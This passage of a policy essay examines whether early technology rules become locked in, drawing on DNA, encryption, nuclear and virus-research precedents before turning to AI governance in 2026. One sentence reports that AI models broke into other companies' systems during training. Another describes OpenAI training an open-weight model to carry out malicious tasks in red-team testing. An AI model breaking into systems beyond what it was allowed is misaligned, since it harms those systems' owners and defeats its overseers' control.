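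The organisation behind the rules lasted much longer than the restrictions. In the 1980s the committee took on the review of gene therapy experiments, and it survived a later NIH director's attempt to abolish it in 1996. NIH (2019) ended the committee's review of individual gene therapy trials because other bodies were by then overseeing them. The guidelines are still in force. NIH (2025) began an overhaul almost 50 years after issuing them, and NIH announced a draft replacement on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page in August 2026. Someone who wants to keep options open might welcome this persistence, because a committee that still exists can tighten the rules again if necessary.

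### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects its users, but the US government feared that foreign armies and criminals would use it to hide their activities. Americans could use any encryption at home, but the government treated strong encryption as a weapon when it was exported. In the early 1990s, it generally let companies export only products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key.

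*Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes how the controls were loosened. In October 1996 President Clinton's administration allowed exports of encryption with 56-bit keys if the maker agreed to develop a "key recovery" system within two years. Such a system would let a third party, such as the police, obtain the key. The administration dropped that condition in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength to private buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and that October the government relaxed them further for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

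Software companies had complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors whose products were just as strong, and privacy groups campaigned alongside them. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the controls violated the right to free speech, although other courts had upheld them. Congress considered a bill to abolish many of the controls, but two of the five House committees that worked on it produced much more restrictive versions. The bill never became law, but the administration relaxed the controls anyway.

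The limits were also becoming less useful. In 1998, the year the government relaxed its rules on 56-bit keys, campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. A foreign company that bought American software with such a key got weak protection and could buy better protection elsewhere.

An expiry date did not end the Commerce Department's export controls. The law behind them lapsed in 1994, but the president kept them going by executive order, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out. Pressure from a rich industry ended the strictest controls. That is encouraging for anyone who fears lock-in, but companies that lose money because of a rule will press just as hard against it when it is still needed.

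### Nuclear power and home taping

Early rules can also push a technology in a direction that is hard to change later. In the 1950s, American researchers were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962, according to *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024), the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favour the same designs. Reactors cooled with ordinary water went on to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not think them the most promising for safety or efficiency. Engineers are only now returning to some of the alternatives, such as molten salt reactors.

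Bryan and Teodoridis blame regulators for the dominance of water-cooled reactors. But the US Navy had already chosen these reactors for its submarines, which gave the reactors' builders a head start, and the design might have become dominant without the regulators' help.

People also disagree about how much regulation added to the cost of nuclear power. Critics of regulation point out that American officials changed safety requirements while plants were being built, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Builders had to redo finished work and meanwhile pay interest on their loans. Others blame the high interest rates of the period, slower growth in demand for electricity, and the practice of building each plant to a new design with an inexperienced crew. South Korea repeatedly built similar reactors and kept its costs down, although it had safety rules too.

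These causes are hard to separate. If workers stand idle waiting for an inspector, for example, the accounts may show only that they were unproductive. Winter and Bullock's claim that barriers to nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths depends on regulation being a large part of the cost, because if plants would have been expensive anyway, utilities would have kept burning coal.

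The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Winter and Bullock also cite, was a much smaller mistake. It required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay a royalty to the music industry and to include a system that blocked copies of copies. It did not cover ordinary computers, which people were soon using to copy music. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that an early portable MP3 player was not covered either.

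Congress has never repealed the act. It covers so few of the devices people use that it does little harm and hardly anyone would gain from campaigning against it. This fits the evidence from referendums that policies last longest when few people are interested in them. An obsolete rule could do more damage with a technology that favours attackers, because legislators might believe they had dealt with the danger.

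### The pause on virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread through the air between mammals. Scientists call this gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government (2014) named the bodies that would review the question and said the pause would end when a new policy was adopted. It expected the reviews to take six months and the policy another three.

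The funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it that December, when the health department issued a framework for deciding which risky proposals to fund. The pause was to end only when officials finished a policy, and nothing happened when they missed their target. Even evidence in 2015 that the research was safe would not have ended the pause before the policy was ready.

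Something similar happened ten years later. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. A year later, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months. The United States Government policy of July 2026 turned the suspension into a lasting ban on funding, which NIH's director described in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition. In September, NIH was still holding back projects it had flagged in 2025 because it had not yet worked out its own requirements.

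These rules have changed too often to count as locked in. The 2026 policy replaced four earlier ones, the oldest from 2012. Governments could rewrite them easily because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains, no general federal law covers laboratory safety. But a president can tighten the rules as well as loosen them without Congress, and the 2026 policy made them stricter.

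The new ban has no end date. The White House science office must review it at least every four years, but it stays in force unless officials decide to change it. Microbiologists have the strongest reason to seek a change, but they are a much weaker lobby than the software industry. Their professional society has already objected that the policy is so broad it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

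### How a fixed number ages

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for its reasoning model R1, had cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so the full cost was higher. But even if the full computing cost had been ten times the reported figure, the model would have been well below the bill's $100 million threshold.

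DeepSeek-V3 would also have fallen below the bill's other threshold. Engineers usually estimate that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the law's threshold for training calculations, but the $100 million cost threshold could rise only with inflation. A model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, so the agency could not have extended the law to a model as cheap to train as DeepSeek-V3, however low it set the threshold for calculations. If training costs halve every year, as in the earlier example of a model that can design a virus, an ability that first costs $100 million to train will cost about $6 million four years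 later, and a law with a fixed cost threshold will miss most of the models that have it.

The European Union's AI Act is easier to update in some places than in others.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The amount of training, 10²⁵ calculations, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" | The European Commission |
| The list of high-risk uses | The Commission, but only within eight areas that the act already names |
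| The definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" | The European Parliament and the member states, by passing a new law |
| The list of banned practices | The European Parliament and the member states, by passing a new law |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the computing in the first row. The Commission could lower the threshold, or designate a smaller model that is as capable as the ones above it. The Parliament or the member states can block a change to the threshold. The Commission's power to make such changes renews automatically every five years unless one of them objects.

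Adjustable numbers would not have been enough if the act had passed sooner. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the first draft, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long and did not mention large language models or generative AI. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, so they had time to add rules for general-purpose models. If they had finished in 2022, they would have needed a new law within months.

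### What happens when rules expire

An end date is the most obvious protection against lock-in, but legislators can renew the rule. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) counted temporary laws in Israel and found that most had expired. They had also become more common, rising from 3.49% of the laws passed by the first parliament to 15.41% of those passed by the nineteenth. Some of these laws may have dealt with temporary problems, and their expiry would then be weak evidence that legislators will give up a rule that somebody still wants.

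American legislators have been less willing to let government agencies close. From 1976 onwards, 35 states passed general sunset laws, which require legislators to review agencies regularly and decide whether to keep them. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* reports that states have closed few agencies this way and that some have repealed their sunset laws. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the process in Texas. An agency first evaluates itself, and then the staff of a special commission examine its costs and whether anyone still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and makes a recommendation, and the agency closes if the legislature does nothing.

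Sunset laws can improve agencies without closing them. A 2025 study by Jones and Quandt compared US states from 1963 to 2022. According to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, it separated sunset laws for agencies from those for individual rules, which earlier research had lumped together. Sunset laws for agencies brought the most consistent gains in efficiency. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that those for rules helped only if legislators examined each rule properly and it lapsed unless they voted to keep it. Where renewal was automatic, the expiry dates were only symbolic. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute. The study also measured efficiency rather than the removal of bad rules, so it is only indirect evidence about whether early rules get locked in.

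Laws passed in response to a new danger may be especially hard to end. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave 16 of its surveillance powers an end date in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, which finally lapsed in 2020. Few politicians want to let a security measure expire and then take the blame for the next attack. A restriction on a technology that might help terrorists would probably be hard to end for the same reason. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, who examined temporary laws from the period after the 2001 attacks, thinks temporary legislation should be normal in some fields despite its political "dark side".

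### Designing a rule that can end

In these cases, the clearest feature that might help a government undo a rule is having an official who can change it without a new law. NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines three times in 18 months once it had a procedure for changing them, and the Clinton administration loosened the encryption controls while Congress was still arguing. Changing the Audio Home Recording Act would have required an act of Congress, and nobody pursued one. Naming a reviewer who can only give advice helps less, as the virus pause showed.

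Opposition from influential people also helped relax the restrictions on DNA research and encryption. Leading biologists wanted looser DNA rules, software companies wanted to export encryption, and few people made money from either restriction. Policymakers can partly control who profits from a rule by not giving royalties or protected markets to companies that will later defend it. But they cannot ensure that the people hurt by a rule are well organised, and should not always want to.

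An end date makes an early rule easier to undo if the rule does lapse and nobody can extend it routinely or by decree. End dates are a reasonable default for most technologies, but they are riskier for an engineered pathogen, because a deadlocked legislature could let the ban end by accident. It might be safer for the ban to become a licensing system on the set date, so that inaction would loosen the rule without removing it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) similarly recommends regular review as the default for new technologies but separate planning for extreme risks.

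Little is known about whether it helps to state in advance what would lift a rule, because none of these restrictions had a test that depended on evidence of harm. The pause on virus research came closest, but its test was whether officials had written a policy. A better test might have named the experiments that would settle how dangerous the research was, who would run them during the pause, and which results would end it. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a set of attacks that defenders had to withstand before the developer could release it.

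## How governments and developers have handled AI

Developers have rarely had to show that defenders can cope before they release an AI model, even when they publish its weights and so can never withdraw it. The US government considered restricting such releases in 2024 and decided to wait. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and in July the department's telecommunications agency reported that the evidence did not yet justify limits. It recommended that the government collect evidence of the risks, compare it with agreed thresholds, and be ready to restrict later models if the danger grew.

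The advice kept open only the choice about later models, and it depended on continued monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models that July. The same month, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no enforceable American rules written for open-weight models. The European Union's voluntary code for all general-purpose models concentrated on safeguards before release, because a developer can hardly monitor people who run a model on their own computers.

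### Open weights in 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that restarted the argument over restricting open weights. It nearly matched the best American models and alarmed Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights.

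The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open-weight models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many of the US military's systems. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports that the companies also thought restrictions would drive more users to Chinese AI. The comparison with software is only partly convincing. When open-source software is dangerous, the cause is usually a mistake, and most users are glad to install the fix. An open-weight model is dangerous because of an ability that some users want, and a criminal has no reason to switch to a safer version.

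The White House exempted American open models from the voluntary reviews that President Trump had ordered in June, while it was still working out how to run them. Ramkumar (2026) reported on 4 August, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, that the reviews would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Officials could have access to such a model up to 30 days before its release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua added that an open-weight model might face review later if its abilities increased sharply. Hess (2026) noted in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

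If irreversibility were the main concern, the exemption would cover the wrong models, because a test before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model. The exemption is easier to defend while open models trail closed ones, because testing the best closed models gives a government some idea of what open ones will be able to do next. But the reviews test for hacking skills, so they would give little warning of biological risks.

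The US government has restricted Chinese models in narrower ways. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October there was still no general ban and the models' developers were not on the government's trade blacklist. Public bodies faced restrictions on what they could buy, and American companies were making it harder for rivals to train models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a release, but only at certain chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious one, since a government can block chip shipments even when it can't stop people from downloading a model.

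China might not keep its models open. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance these aims. American policy therefore has to allow for the supply of strong Chinese open models either continuing or suddenly stopping.

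### Tiered release, or waiting for a warning

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Under their plan, developers could keep publishing most models. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was useful to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers might experiment with the model on a protected server without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open in any of these ways.

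Verified downloads look like the weakest part of this plan. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone put the weights online about a week later. If 500 researchers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39%, and a single leak is enough to make the weights public. A protected server avoids this problem, but its users depend on whoever runs it, and many supporters of open weights want to escape that dependence.

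So far, developers have set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. OpenAI delayed the release, trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Since the release, users have made hundreds of versions without the safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and did not publish comparable test results.

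OpenAI's standard gets looser with every release, because each new model becomes part of the comparison for the next. If each model is allowed to be 20% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about six times as dangerous as the starting point, although no single step was substantial. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but it would also stop a careful developer from publishing a model when a careless one had already published something just as dangerous, even though withholding it would protect nobody.

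The blogger Scott Alexander would not restrict open models until something goes wrong. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he predicts that criminals will use them for hacking, possibly causing billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will then ban them. He thinks the public resents paying to prevent a disaster but demands action after a small one. He therefore argues that people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that would come without warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He expects even bioterrorism to give some warning, because AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

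Alexander also relies on the best open models staying behind the best closed ones. He puts the gap at about six months and expects it to last. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In July 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. The current gap is therefore probably near the bottom of the 2024 range. It also depends on whether unreleased models are counted, because companies now hold back some of their best models, and an open model may be closer to what the public can use than to what the companies have built.

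Six months is enough time to patch a software flaw, but some other defences take far longer. Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the introduction of Covid vaccines.

Alexander concedes that terrorists attempt biological attacks so rarely that a small attack might not come first as a warning. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings, or a year and a half if deadliness doubles every two months. If somebody attempted an attack once every two years on average, there would be a 47% chance of no attempt in that time. Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough to act. But a ban after the first attack could not remove models that people had already downloaded,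 so it would help only against attacks that need a better model.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models from universities and start-ups. He would not ban open weights or wait for an attack before acting. He doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but he would use test results to decide. Tests could reveal a dangerous ability, though most existing ones measure only how well a model can help attackers. He accepts that testing would have to be global, which means persuading China to take part. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones.

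### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave about 50 organisations a head start on repairing important software. Anthropic made a wider release conditional on better safeguards, without setting a date, and opened its access programme for security professionals six months later.

Defenders used the head start to find flaws faster than they could repair them. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Even if they did all that patching after the April announcement, the rest would have taken about nine more months at the same pace. They may well have sped up, because many of the reports were new in May. The hundreds of flaws found in Firefox and the many fixes to the Linux kernel that autumn suggest that large projects were able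 to use the help. But programmers had other strong models by autumn, so these results cannot all be credited to Mythos Preview.

The head start helped organisations much less if they did not install fixes. Holding back Mythos Preview could not have stopped the AI-assisted attacks that British officials saw increasing from September, because those attacks used known weaknesses. It might have prevented attacks that relied on new flaws, but nobody can confirm this without comparing 2026 with a year in which Anthropic released the model to everyone.

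Such a lead may last no more than about six months. If open models trail the best closed ones by that much, an open model with similar hacking skills would have been expected around October. Alexander wrote in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A company that withholds a model for longer than the lag protects very little and keeps the model from defenders who are not its partners.

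Anthropic picked those partners itself, so a private company decided whose software would be repaired first. By July, the US government had begun to take over such decisions. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official, however, told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The White House also set up a software-flaw clearinghouse with industry, which may be more useful than choosing customers if repair is still the bottleneck.

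The government could control the availability of closed models. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest models until the review framework was ready, and that two versions of Anthropic's Mythos were shut down. This power is worrying if officials might use it against companies they dislike, especially because the framework is secret.

Limits on who can use a model start at release, so they cannot prevent accidents while the model is still being trained. According to Xinhua, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training.

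### Overriding state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tried tying the moratorium to federal broadband money, and then discussed shortening it to five years, but the compromise failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The Trump administration and some members of Congress kept trying. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of the later steps in the table.

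| Date | Step | Effect on state AI laws | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Would have suspended most of them | The Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Created a task force to challenge them in court, and cut some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones | States went on passing laws |
| March 2026 | White House plan for a federal law | Sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress had not passed one by late November |
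| July 2026 | Draft statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Would treat them as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal in late November |
| November 2026 | New outline of the House bill | Would override weaker ones and keep stronger ones | Goes to a House with a Democratic majority in January |

None of the executive branch's steps has the force of a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can abolish state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

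Winter and Bullock opposed the ten-year moratorium because it would have left states waiting for Congress whenever a new danger appeared. Its length made this worse. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year of a danger that only a new law could deal with, the chance of at least one appearing would be 65% over ten years, compared with 27% over the three years in the June 2026 House draft. Congress could have acted in the meantime, but McDaniel found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026) that members were more willing to regulate AI but still unlikely to do so quickly.

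Supporters of pre-emption reply that 50 sets of rules can close options too. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A start-up, unlike Google, may not be able to afford lawyers to work out what those rules are. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016. If California's rules become the national standard in practice, people in other states have to live with choices made by legislators they cannot vote out.

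This is a good argument for a national rule, but not for having no rule. It also assumes that state laws are hard to change, which Colorado's experience suggests may not be true. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a lighter one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The first version did not become permanent, although a legislature under that much pressure may remove a useful rule as easily as a bad one.

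The latest House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is a compromise. As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed making it a floor, so that states could exceed the federal rules but not fall below them. A floor keeps more options open than the moratorium did, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Judges might also struggle to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one if, for example, it required fewer audits but faster reports of accidents.

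### Rules with a trigger

A conditional rule is meant to settle when to act before anyone knows which company will have to stop. It specifies a dangerous ability, a test for it, the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model passes the test, and what happens if they are missing. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a virus, the developer will not release it until its filters have withstood a month of attacks by outside experts. Until a model passes the test, the rule places almost no burden on developers.

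Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to write parts of them into law. Anthropic published one of the earliest plans, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities.

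In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to add stricter security and filters when it released Claude Opus 4, because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Acting without proof is sensible when tests are weak, but the safeguards covered only Anthropic's own model. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Nobody outside the companies could tell, because Anthropic had not disclosed its exact tests and thresholds.

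In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training regardless of what its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company also said that a developer acting alone could not meet some of the requirements for the most capable models. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for its safety work. It would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

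Kaplan's argument is strongest when rivals are close behind. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a careless competitor and pauses for a year. The competitor then builds the first dangerous model, three months later than Anthropic would have. If Anthropic were two years ahead, the same pause would delay the first dangerous model by the full year. It therefore makes some sense for a developer to promise a delay only when it is in the lead.

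Critics say the new policy leaves too much to Anthropic's judgement. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, read a draft and told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, organised a statement, signed by over 1,000 people, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers cited the February decision and said that Anthropic was racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

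The critics have a point even if Kaplan is right about unilateral pauses. Anthropic now decides whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant, and it would lose money by answering yes to both. It could have replaced the old promise with one to pause at a stated test result if named competitors agreed to do the same. That would have met Kaplan's objection, left less to the company's discretion, and shown whether the competitors were willing, although they might have needed the government's assurance that such a deal was legal.

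A government can bind every company at once, but it still has to choose a good trigger for its rules. The White House framework applies to models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, a standard that rises with each new model. A model that reached Mythos Preview's April level in October might no longer count as state of the art, although a criminal could do just as much damage with it. Ramkumar reports that companies and officials might also read the phrase differently. The ability to break into a particular hardened network would be a clearer trigger. Within a few years, though, it could cover nearly every model on the market, including many that defenders had learned to handle, so somebody would need the power to raise the threshold.

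### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says countries should urgently agree on this principle. Burnham hopes to turn it into an agreement called the Manchester Compact in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims.

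Burnham had just received a warning from the AI Security Institute. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They added that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. Burnham also told MPs of evidence that AI had helped somebody attack the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

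The compact would mostly prepare governments to act. Incident reports and independent checks would inform them but would not stop a company from building or releasing anything. The principle of human control could become a restriction if governments made it binding and specific, for example by requiring companies to get a person's approval before an AI system trains its successor. In early December the compact was still a proposal, with no agreed text or means of enforcement.

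Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would make it harder for developers to avoid the rules by moving abroad. But international talks can take many years, as those on autonomous weapons have, and Britain does not need the G20's permission to require incident reports from companies that operate there. The independent checks will also need some consequence for models that fail them, or governments may learn that a model is dangerous and have no power to stop its release.
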